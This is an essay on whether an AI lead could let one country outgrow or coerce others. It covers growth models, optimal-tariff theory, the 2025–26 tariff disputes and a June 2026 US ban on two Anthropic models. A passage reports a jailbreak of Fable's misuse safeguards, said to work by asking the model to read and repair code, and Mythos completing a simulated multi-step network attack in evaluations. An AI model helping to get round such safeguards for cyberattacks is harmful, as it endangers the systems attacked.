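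Germany could keep most of the benefit of American AI or very little of it, depending on the price. Suppose a factory adds 100 to German output each year, and could add 300 with American AI. If only one company sells AI that good, it can charge 190, which leaves Germany with 110. If several companies compete and the price falls to 20, Germany keeps 280. National accounts treat the payment as an import of services, so it counts as American output even though the factory is in Germany. The price of AI would then affect the American share of the world economy more than the location of the factories would.

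That price depends on how soon somebody else can supply similar AI. Davidson points out that a company such as ASML, whose skills are very hard to replace, could refuse a bad offer and wait a few months for the second-best AI company to catch up. It would lose that option if the leader kept everyone else from building comparable AI for years. American companies might also use their early profits to buy foreign factories, in which case much of the income from output produced in Germany would go to American owners.

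One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* doubted that competition would keep the price down, since superintelligent systems could coordinate to hold it up. The commenter compared the situation to 1500, when Europeans had better ships but most of the world's labour and raw materials were elsewhere. Although several European powers were competing, the people who supplied the labour and materials did not get most of the gains. But European powers took much of that wealth by conquest and slavery, so the comparison is better evidence of what military superiority can do than of who wins in a market.

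A single company might manage this better than a country because it could refuse any sale that helped others catch up. Davidson imagines an AI company with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake the rest of the world, since nine doublings make $512 trillion. But Davidson estimates that capital would double about once a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the better starting point was the end of the software explosion, when AI would be more capable and capital might double faster, but he still thought the company would probably fail.

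### A second Great Divergence

Historians call the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world the Great Divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers examines whether AI will cause another one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a White House paper from January 2026. The study is much more conventional than Davidson's. The Council accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, citing a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson of 45 percent or more a year, but leaves AGI out of its analysis.

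The forecasts the council collects for more limited AI vary widely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years, Goldman Sachs expects a 7 percent rise in world output, and a paper by Aldasoro and others gives a figure as high as 45 percent for the United States. The council thinks AI investment in 2025 already seems to rule out the lowest figures. For comparison, the earlier information technology revolution raised American output by about 14 percent.

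Even under the highest of these forecasts, the leader would have well under half of the world economy. If American output rose by 45 percent and AI did nothing for anyone else, the American share would go from 25 percent to about 33 percent. The United States would have more bargaining power than it has now, including over tariffs, but it could not outgrow a bloc of the other economies.

The council's data on the current race also show that the United States is further ahead in building AI than in using it. American companies put $109 billion of private investment into AI in 2024, and Chinese companies $9 billion. But Israel, seventh in model quality, was only 11 months behind the frontier, and the United States made up just 19 percent of visits to ChatGPT. Middle-income economies accounted for half of the world's generative AI use in 2024, and low-income economies for less than 1 percent,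 partly because many people there lack electricity.

Poor countries therefore have more to fear from a divergence than rich followers do. They attract manufacturers mainly with cheap labour, and a study by Alonso and others that the council cites finds that the gap widens most if AI replaces unskilled workers. Poor countries also have less reason to automate, because a robot that costs $30,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $60,000 but not one who earns $5,000.

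How far a country falls behind depends on how long it takes to put AI to productive use. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year after AGI. Suppose the leader's economy grows at a constant 18 percent and a follower's grows at 4 percent until it adopts the same technology. After a one-year delay, the leader has gained 13 percent on the follower. After a ten-year delay, the leader's size relative to the follower is about three and a half times what it was at the start. Once the follower adopts the technology, both economies grow at the same rate and the ratio stops changing. To catch up, the follower would have to grow faster than the leader for a time, as Japan once did.

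### Why most economists expect less

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with very good records and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow about 2.5 percent a year, slightly above the usual official projections.

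On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey also asked them to suppose that progress was rapid, with AI better than people at most mental and physical tasks and robots able to help in any home or factory. In that case, they forecast growth of 3.5 percent in 2050. If the United States grew at that rate from now until 2050, and everyone else at 2.5 percent, the US share of world output would reach only about 30 percent.

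The economists gave several reasons, including slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure, government policy, and the modest effects of earlier technologies. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, who observes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

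Jones's explanation is that production has weak links, tasks that hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model around them. In a simple case of their production function, output *Y* depends on software *S* and construction *B*:

1/*Y* = 1/*S* + 1/*B*

If *S* and *B* are both 2, output is 1. If AI makes software unlimited, 1/*S* falls to zero and output rises only to 2, because somebody still has to do the construction. When Jones and Tonetti assume automation continues as it has in the past, growth reaches just 2.5 percent by 2075. If they instead assume the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until about 2060. Jones and Tonetti call these numbers preliminary, and used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks each industry had automated and when.

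A rival model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a much earlier date. In this model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output funds more research. When software research is fully automated and 5 percent of other sectors are automated, the simulation produces infinite growth within six years. Trammell and Korinek's review of the theory finds that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all production, including making more machines, even if research were not automated.

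These economists disagree largely about timing, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once automation removes the last weak links. The survey can't settle how soon that will happen. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation or social norms might delay the use of capable AI, so a forecast of 3.5 percent growth may mostly reflect an expectation of slow adoption. It is weaker evidence about how fast an economy would grow once cheap robots already did nearly everything.

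Weak links would also affect how countries divide the gains. As long as production needs scarce factories, minerals and skilled workers, the people who supply them can demand a share, and most of those people live outside the leading country. One economy could outgrow the rest only if automation removed nearly all of these bottlenecks and the leader kept other countries from using the same automation in the meantime.

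### Resources in space

Davidson suggests that the leading country could use a temporary advantage to claim the energy and materials of the solar system, which no one yet possesses. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He isn't sure this would make one country dominant, since a country with 60 percent of world output might claim only 60 percent of the resources. A country that moved first might get nearly all of them, or its rivals might see the danger and try to stop it.

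Space could matter more for keeping a lead than for gaining one. If the leader had 90 percent of world output but stayed on Earth, its technology would eventually stop improving and the others would catch up. If the leader had claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources by then, the others could copy all of its technology and still have only a ninth of its resources.

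## Whether the leader could set tariffs that others cannot answer

A tariff is a tax that a government charges on goods entering its own territory, so even Cambodia could put a 90 percent tariff on American cars. The leader would need power over other governments only to keep them from retaliating, or to make them give something up in return for tariff relief. Its AI lead would therefore matter mostly after it announced the tariff.

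### Why a large buyer can gain from a tariff

A small country that taxes its imports mostly taxes its own people, because foreign sellers can find other customers at the same price and have no reason to charge it less. A large country buys so much that sellers would struggle to replace it, so they may cut their prices to keep its business.

Suppose a country imports 100 million units of a good at $10 each and then imposes a 25 percent tariff. Foreign sellers cut their price to $9, buyers pay $11.25 including the tariff, and imports fall to 80 million units. The country saves $80 million by paying foreigners $1 less per unit, but it loses about $12.5 million because its people go without 20 million units that were worth more than $10 to them. Its net gain is $67.5 million. Foreign sellers lose about $90 million, so the world is $22.5 million worse off. The economist Joan Robinson defined beggar-thy-neighbour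 policies as those "designed to benefit one nation at the expense of the rest". *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) suggests that American limits on China's access to chips, data and capital might already fit that description.

The best tariff for the importing country depends on the elasticity of foreign export supply, *ε*. This is the percentage by which foreigners reduce what they sell to the country when the price they receive falls by 1 percent. The optimal tariff is

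*t* = 1 / *ε*

When the country buys one more unit, it slightly raises the price of all the others it buys, so the true cost of that unit to the country is the price multiplied by 1 + 1/*ε*. Individual importers ignore this effect, and a tariff of 1/*ε* makes them pay for it. If the elasticity is 4, the optimal tariff is 25 percent. If it is 2, sellers have fewer alternatives and the optimal tariff is 50 percent. For a small country, the elasticity is so large that the optimal tariff is close to zero.

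### Retaliation and dependence

The formula assumes that other countries do not retaliate. In *Optimum Tariffs and Retaliation*, Harry Johnson (1953) worked out what happens if two countries keep responding to each other with the tariff that is best for themselves. He showed that one of them can end up better off than under free trade, provided it has much more market power than the other. Economists had often assumed that both must lose.

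In a simple example, a country gains from a tariff war if it is more than about 1.4 times the size of its opponent. Suppose two countries have straight-line supply and demand curves, and every export supply has an elasticity of one, so that each country's best tariff is 100 percent. If the countries are the same size, a tariff war reduces each one's gains from trade by about 11 percent. If one is three times as large as the other, its gains rise by about 46 percent and the smaller country's fall by 30 percent. Retaliation still helps the smaller country a little, since the larger country's gains would have risen by 64 percent without it.

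A leader that big could absorb retaliation, so it would not need to prevent it. But the example has only two countries, so the smaller one can't sell to anyone else.

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives a country power over another when it could replace their trade more easily than the other country could. The book's main case is Nazi Germany, which bought heavily from the poorer countries of south-eastern Europe. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, but trade with Bulgaria was only between 1 and 2 percent of Germany's total. Ending that trade would have severely damaged Bulgaria's economy with little harm to Germany's.

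Size often produces this kind of imbalance, but a small trade can too. A country that sells only one cheap component that nobody else makes may be harder to replace than one that sells billions of dollars' worth of ordinary goods.

### A formal theory of economic coercion

Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger modelled this idea in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023). In their model, a dominant country threatens to cut off a target that refuses its demand. It can demand at most the difference between what the target gets from the relationship and what the target could get from its next best alternative. If a target earns 100 by dealing with the leader and could earn 70 elsewhere, it will give up anything worth less than 30 but refuse to give up more, however rich the leader is.

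The leader can demand more if it links several threats. Suppose a country depends on the leader for finance, software and a market for its exports, and losing each would cost it $30 billion. Threatening all three at once could make it accept a single demand that costs it almost $90 billion, such as breaking off trade with the leader's rival. Large countries with many kinds of ties abroad therefore have more leverage than their share of any one market indicates.

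The value of a threat also rises steeply as the leader comes close to being the only supplier. In one standard case, where rival products are moderately good substitutes, losing a supplier with half of the market doubles the effective cost of the goods, losing one with 80 percent multiplies it by five, and losing one with 90 percent multiplies it by ten. A fairly small alternative supplier can therefore take away much of a dominant supplier's power.

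Countries that expect to be coerced can reduce their dependence on the leader before it makes any demands. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024) models this response. In the model, each country that buys less from the leader protects itself but makes the leader's network less useful to everyone else, so more countries leave. The world economy splits up further than any of them wanted. A leader might therefore do better by promising in advance to limit its demands, if others believe the promise.

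### What an AI lead would change

An AI lead could give the leader more market power as a buyer by making its economy larger. Let *k* be the leader's share of world demand for some traded good. Suppose that when the price falls by 1 percent, producers supply 1 percent less and buyers in other countries buy 1 percent more. The leader's optimal tariff is then *k* / (2 − *k*).

| Leader's share of world demand | Elasticity of supply it faces | Optimal tariff |
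|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 5% |
| 25% | 7 | 14% |
| 50% | 3 | 33% |
| 75% | 1.7 | 60% |

A leader with a quarter of world demand, roughly the American share of world output, would gain most from a tariff of about 14 percent. If automation raised its share to the 60 percent that Davidson imagines, its best tariff would be about 43 percent, and exporters would have few other places to sell.

The same automation could also make the leader buy less from abroad. If its robots made the clothes, machines and car parts that it now imports, its share of the demand for traded goods might fall from half to a third, and its optimal tariff would drop from 33 to 20 percent. A threat to close its market would matter less to countries that had already lost most of their sales there. Other countries could also do less harm to the leader by withholding goods, because it would buy fewer from them. A completely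 self-sufficient leader could ignore other countries' tariffs but could not influence those countries with its own.

The leader would presumably keep exporting AI. Abba Lerner showed in 1936 that a uniform tax on all imports has the same long-run effect as a uniform tax on all exports, because foreigners who sell less to a country can afford less of what it sells. A leader with the only superhuman AI could therefore, in principle, use a tariff to sell less of it at a higher price. The effect would be small if its AI companies had no competitors, since they would already be charging the most profitable price.

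Other states' trade with one another limits the leader's power as a buyer and seller. An exporter shut out of the leader's market loses only the difference between the price there and the price elsewhere. If it sends a fifth of its exports to the leader and can sell them elsewhere at a 10 percent discount, it loses 2 percent of its export income. Other states can also retaliate together. In the formula above, a country with 2 percent of world demand has an optimal tariff of only 1 percent. Twenty such countries acting together would have 40 percent of demand and an optimal tariff of 25 percent, so the leader has good reason to negotiate with each of them separately.

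### The United States and China

The tariff disputes of 2025 and 2026 are the best recent evidence of how governments behave under this kind of pressure, but none of them tested AI superiority. The United States was only months ahead of China in AI, and the pressure came mainly from the size of the US market.

Between February and April 2025, the Trump administration raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China raised its own on American goods to 125 percent. China couldn't match the American tariffs dollar for dollar because it bought much less from the United States than it sold there. On 4 April it also began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and magnets containing them.

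Rare earths are metals that go into electric motors, missiles and many other products, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. They are a chokepoint, a supply that others need and can get from only one or a few countries. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare earth compounds and metals in 2024, but within weeks of the new controls, car makers were running short of magnets, and Ford stopped building one of its models in Chicago for a week. In May the two governments agreed to cut their new tariffs to 30 percent on the American side and 10 percent on the Chinese side.

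China greatly widened its rare-earth controls in October 2025, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff in response. Three weeks later, the two governments instead agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October controls but kept the April ones. The United States cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many Chinese-owned companies.

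The truce still holds. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that its end date would move from 10 November to 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent thought China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm products. On 9 November China extended its suspension of the controls to match.

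On 25 November the United States proposed a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the roughly 25 percent that dates from 2018. Almazora (2026), in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*, reports that the tariff stays within the limit set by the truce, would exempt about $30 billion of imports, and could rise to 40 percent if China broke the agreement.

China thus still faces substantial American tariffs, and the United States can still impose them. But tariffs of 145 percent lasted about a month and did not make China give in. China's large economy and other customers helped it hold out, but the magnets gave it an effective reply. This is what one would expect from Hirschman's argument, since American companies could replace most Chinese goods more easily than a cheap input with no other large source.

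### The European Union

The European Union (EU) looked well placed to resist. Its economy is the world's second largest or roughly level with China's, depending on exchange rates, and its governments negotiate on trade as a single bloc. In 2025 it prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. It also had the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023. If another country uses economic pressure to force a policy change, the law allows the EU to respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts.

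The EU used neither. In July 2025 it accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States, half the rate Trump had threatened, and agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. It also said that its companies would buy $750 billion of American energy and invest $600 billion in the United States, though it has no power to make them do so.

The law is slow to use. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (Global Trade Policy Observatory, November 2026) notes that a majority of member governments must first agree that coercion is taking place, so hesitant members can block a response before anyone has proposed one. The paper suggests letting the European Commission, the EU's executive, make that finding while governments keep control of the response. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) likewise argues that the EU already has the tool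 it needs against coercion and that the obstacle is political.

Part of that obstacle is military. In *Trade and Economic Coercion* (IEP@BU, 2026), the economist Italo Colantone observes that Europe relies on American protection and on Chinese supplies of many important materials and parts, leaving market power as its one undoubted asset. When the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the 2025 deal, he cited Ukraine and European security as well as trade. This looks like the linked threats in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model. The United States did not have to threaten to withdraw its protection, because European governments could infer the risk.

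The EU behaved differently when the demand was larger. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs of 10 percent, rising to 25 percent in June, unless the United States could buy Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. European leaders openly discussed using the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Trump withdrew the threat within a week, after talks with NATO's secretary general, without obtaining Greenland. Share prices had also fallen sharply, so it is hard to know how much the European response contributed to his decision. The two episodes still fit the inequality for a target's decision, in which a state may give in to a threat when the demand is tolerable but resist the same threat when it is not.

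The 2025 deal has not ended US pressure on the EU. Trump later threatened a 25 percent tariff on European cars and accused the EU of breaking its promises, according to a report linked in Gulf News' *Trump proposes new tariffs of up to 20% on 14 economies*. In November 2026, the United States proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, though the EU's rate would broadly stay at or below 15 percent. The EU is now preparing a faster tool, tentatively called ReadyEU, that could block goods and services from its market of 450 million consumers. Ma (2026), in *EU reportedly nears new trade tool to restrict market access*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission will present it on 9 December.

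### Canada

Canada is much more exposed than China or the EU. Its economy is less than a tenth the size of the American one, and in 2024 about three-quarters of its goods exports went to the United States. It has held out for months, even though by Hirschman's reasoning it should be easy to coerce.

In July 2026 the United States threatened Canada with 50 percent tariffs over what it called discrimination against American alcohol, dairy products and vehicles. The two governments came close to a deal in August, and Trump delayed the tariffs for three days while they tried to finish it (Ventura, 2026, *Trump Delays 50% Canada Tariffs*). The talks collapsed when Canada walked out over last-minute American terms. Trump told CNN that he had added new conditions at the end (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *‘Sounds like me’*).

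American tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods took effect on 22 August. On 8 September, Canada imposed tariffs of 15, 25 and 50 percent on an equal value of American goods, covering more than 700 products. Trump told Canadian leaders to "fall in line" or face something far worse, according to The New Indian Express' *Canada strikes back at US with retaliatory tariffs as trade war escalates* (2026). At the end of September, the United States banned imports of Canadian alcohol, motorcycles and some dairy products.

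The United States made the first small retreat. On 23 October Trump signed an order that removed plywood, packing crates, some machinery and other goods from the tariff list, and added valves, carpets and waste products. Susan Collins, a Republican senator fighting for re-election in Maine, had requested the change. KSL's *Trump removes 50% tariffs on Canadian products* quotes her as saying that farmers rely on Canadian equipment and packaging that American suppliers either don't make or can't replace cheaply. The dependence of a few potato and blueberry growers in Maine on Canadian goods thus gave Canada a little of the protection that rare earths gave China.

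Canada may still concede something. *Canada makes case for U.S. trade deal sooner rather than later* (Kapelos, Ha and Walsh, 2026) reports that Canadian negotiators privately urged the government in November to make a deal soon and avoid the economic pain of waiting out Trump's last two years in office. Both governments hope to agree a preliminary deal at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Prime Minister Mark Carney expects any deal to remove the 50 percent tariffs, according to *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks* (Percival, 2026). But Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, admits that the country may not get back to tariff-free trade, and Trump has threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars to 50 percent on 1 January.

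Steve Verheul, who held Charette's job during Trump's first term, warns against an interim deal that leaves some tariffs in place, because Canada might never get rid of them. His warning reflects the fear of further demands that, in Sechser's theory, makes weaker states refuse. Canada can also look for other buyers, as Carney did in Asia in November, but new markets take years to build, and Canada's factories and pipelines are mostly set up to supply the United States.

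Canada's case supports the weak version of the claim better than the strong one. The United States can probably get better terms than before, but it could not get them on demand, even from a neighbour that depends on it heavily.

### Cambodia and Brazil

Cambodia is a closer match to the state that can't refuse. In 2024 it sent nearly two-fifths of its exports to the United States, much of that clothing and footwear, but supplied about 0.4 percent of American imports. In April 2025 Trump announced a 49 percent tariff on its goods. Cambodia offered to cut its own tariffs instead of retaliating, and the American rate fell to 36 percent in July and 19 percent in August. In October Cambodia agreed to remove tariffs on all American industrial and farm goods.

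The United States used the same leverage to stop a war. When Cambodia and Thailand began fighting over their border in July 2025, Trump told both that he would not make trade deals with them while they fought, and they agreed to a ceasefire within days. Both governments valued access to the American market enough to negotiate, but this did not resolve their border dispute, and fighting broke out again in December.

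Cambodia's concessions have given it only limited security. The New Indian Express' *Major economies balk at new US tariffs over 'unfair' trade* (2026) lists it among the 14 economies facing new tariffs. Its rate is 18 percent, one point below the rate it negotiated. Singapore, another small economy on the list, said it was very disappointed and denied subsidising its manufacturers.

Brazil refused a political demand backed by tariffs. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods and demanded an end to former president Jair Bolsonaro's trial for plotting a coup. Brazil's supreme court convicted Bolsonaro in September. In November the United States exempted Brazilian coffee, beef and some other foods, whose prices were worrying American shoppers. Only about an eighth of Brazil's exports went to the United States, and China bought more than twice as much. When the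 United States proposed further tariffs in November 2026, the Brazilian president's office said it would "not yield to this type of threat".

Cambodia depended far more on the American market than Brazil did, and the United States also asked it for less. Cambodia could easily cut its tariff on American machinery, since it wanted cheap machinery anyway, but Brazil's government would have had to override the courts to stop the trial of a former president. The same American president used the same kind of tariff against both countries and got very different results, but we can't tell from these two cases which difference mattered more.

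### Courts, prices and voters at home

The most serious setbacks to American tariffs came from inside the United States. Trump had imposed most of the 2025 tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate imports during an emergency. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorise tariffs. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) explains that the ruling covered both the global tariffs of April 2025 and the earlier ones over fentanyl. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the phrase about regulating importation "cannot bear such weight" (quoted in Just Security's *What Just Happened*). According to Thomson Reuters, more than $175 billion in refunds is potentially at stake.

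The government has been rebuilding its tariffs under other laws ever since.

| Legal basis | Tariff | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Global and fentanyl tariffs of 2025 | Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026 |
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | Temporary 10% global tariff | Trade court ruled against it 2–1 in May 2026; the July tariffs later replaced it |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | 10% and 12.5% on 60 partners, over forced labour | In force since July 2026 |
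| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | 50% on about $20 billion of Canadian goods | In force since August 2026, with changes in October |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | Up to 20% on 14 economies, over excess factory capacity | Proposal; January 2027 at the earliest |

The courts therefore slowed the president more than they stopped him. Under IEEPA he could start collecting a tariff within weeks or even days of announcing it. A tariff under Section 301 requires an investigation, a hearing and a public comment period, and the latest investigation took eight months. That delay gives the target country time to find other customers, lobby American importers or wait for an election. Section 338 still allows a faster response, as the case of Canada shows.

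Americans also paid most of the cost of the 2025 tariffs. Almazora cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that about 90 percent of it fell on American businesses and households. The Kiel Institute, a German economics institute, put the American share at 96 percent in *America's Own Goal* (2026). Studies of the 2018 tariffs had found much the same. The New York Fed later estimated that the 2025 tariffs had added 2.9 percentage points to goods inflation by February 2026.

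These estimates can be used to calculate the optimal tariff. If foreign sellers bear a tenth of a tariff, the elasticity of their export supply must be about nine times the elasticity of American demand for imports. If a 1 percent rise in price cuts American imports by 1 percent, the supply elasticity is 9 and the optimal tariff is about 11 percent. If it cuts them by 2 percent, the optimal tariff is under 6 percent. Rates between 15 and 50 percent were therefore probably too high to benefit the United States as a buyer, even without retaliation. Foreign sellers may bear more of a tariff after several years, as some steel exporters did after 2018. Sellers also lose sales if they don't cut their prices, so a tariff can put pressure on them even while it costs Americans money.

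American inflation was 3.7 percent in September 2026, partly because of tariffs, and the cost of living was a central issue in the midterm elections, in which the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. The president can still keep the tariffs in place, because Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. But a president who orders further increases now risks more political damage.

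An AI boom could loosen these limits. A government whose economy was growing by 20 percent a year could easily afford to compensate shoppers for higher prices. One that used obedient AI in place of officials and judges might not have to worry about courts or elections either, though it would then be a different kind of government from the one that lost in February 2026. Cheap robots could also build the packing equipment that Maine's farmers now buy from Canada, which would resolve Senator Collins's complaint. But Canada would already have lost those customers, so a tariff on the equipment would no longer hurt it.

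## Whether the leader could coerce by withholding AI

A leader whose robots made everything it needed would have little power as a buyer, but it could still be the only seller of the best AI. It could threaten to cut off other states' access to that AI instead of taxing their goods. As in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model, the strength of this threat would depend on how good the next best AI was. There is some evidence of how this works in practice, because in June 2026 the United States briefly cut off its allies from two of its most capable AI models.

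### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a state can use an ordinary commercial network against the people who depend on it. Many networks grow around a few hubs, because each new user makes a large hub more useful to the next. A state with legal power over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut users off (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, it needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub.

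One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained records from SWIFT's American data centre to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Three years later Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, though it was also under an oil embargo. In 2022 SWIFT disconnected several large Russian banks, but Russia went on fighting in Ukraine.

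Closed AI models have a similar hub. Someone in Lisbon or Jakarta sends a prompt to a data centre that an American company controls, and the model's weights never leave the company's servers. The company can cut off access at any time. It can also keep records of what its customers send. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it detect misuse. A government that obtained such records could learn a lot about foreign companies' code and plans.

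Cloud services are a second hub. If a company downloads an open-weight model to avoid American ones but runs it on rented American chips, the cloud provider can still cut it off. The November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies works this way.

A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a hospital can change its AI model without persuading other hospitals to do the same. The leader's hold on its users therefore depends more on how good its models are and how hard they are to replace.

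AI models get harder to replace as people use them for more things. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how companies connect models to sales platforms, code-management tools and AI agents, sometimes with settings that adopt the newest version automatically. If a company loses access to the model, all of these can fail at once. Before switching to another model, the company may have to repeat its tests and check what it has promised customers about their data.

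Suppose AI does 5 percent of a company's work and takes two months to replace. Losing it would reduce the company's output for the year by less than 1 percent. If AI does 60 percent of the work and takes six months to replace, the reduction would be 30 percent. A company that keeps a second supplier ready would lose much less.

### The June 2026 directive

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse, particularly for cyberattacks, and Mythos lacks some of them. Anthropic had put Fable on general sale only days before the order, while only selected organisations could use Mythos.

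At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to let any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, use either model without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Its older models kept working. The research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

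The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two accounts that followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak (a way round Fable's safeguards) that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon. By Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was to ask the model to read some code and repair its flaws. It said this had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

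The government may have had other motives for the ban. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would explain a ban on foreigners better than a jailbreak does, since Americans can use a jailbreak too. The government reportedly planned no similar order for other models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon had also been in a dispute with Anthropic for months, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the ban.

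The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of its product reaching military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before used that provision against every foreigner.

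It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The government could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. But the regulations let companies give foreigners in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it.

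A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. But Anthropic had complied within hours of receiving the letter, long before any court could have decided whether the order was lawful.

### Refusing allies and restoring access

The ban surprised governments that considered themselves partners. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost Fable without warning.

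British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption from the ban for British people and companies. An anonymous American official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (*Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026)). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites an anonymous source close to Trump who put Britain's chances at zero. No ally is known to have received an exemption while the full ban lasted.

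The G7 leaders met that week in Évian, France. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a single provider for critical infrastructure. Rose, Rinke and Payne report in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* that the leaders discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models.

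Americans got access back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 institutions, all American, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Fable remained unavailable.

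On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. According to DW, Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed. The promise to report malicious activity also gives the government some of the view into the network that Farrell and Newman describe.

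### Access by permission

Anthropic began restricting its best models before the government did. In April it announced the first version of Mythos but did not release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and agencies access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, found that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

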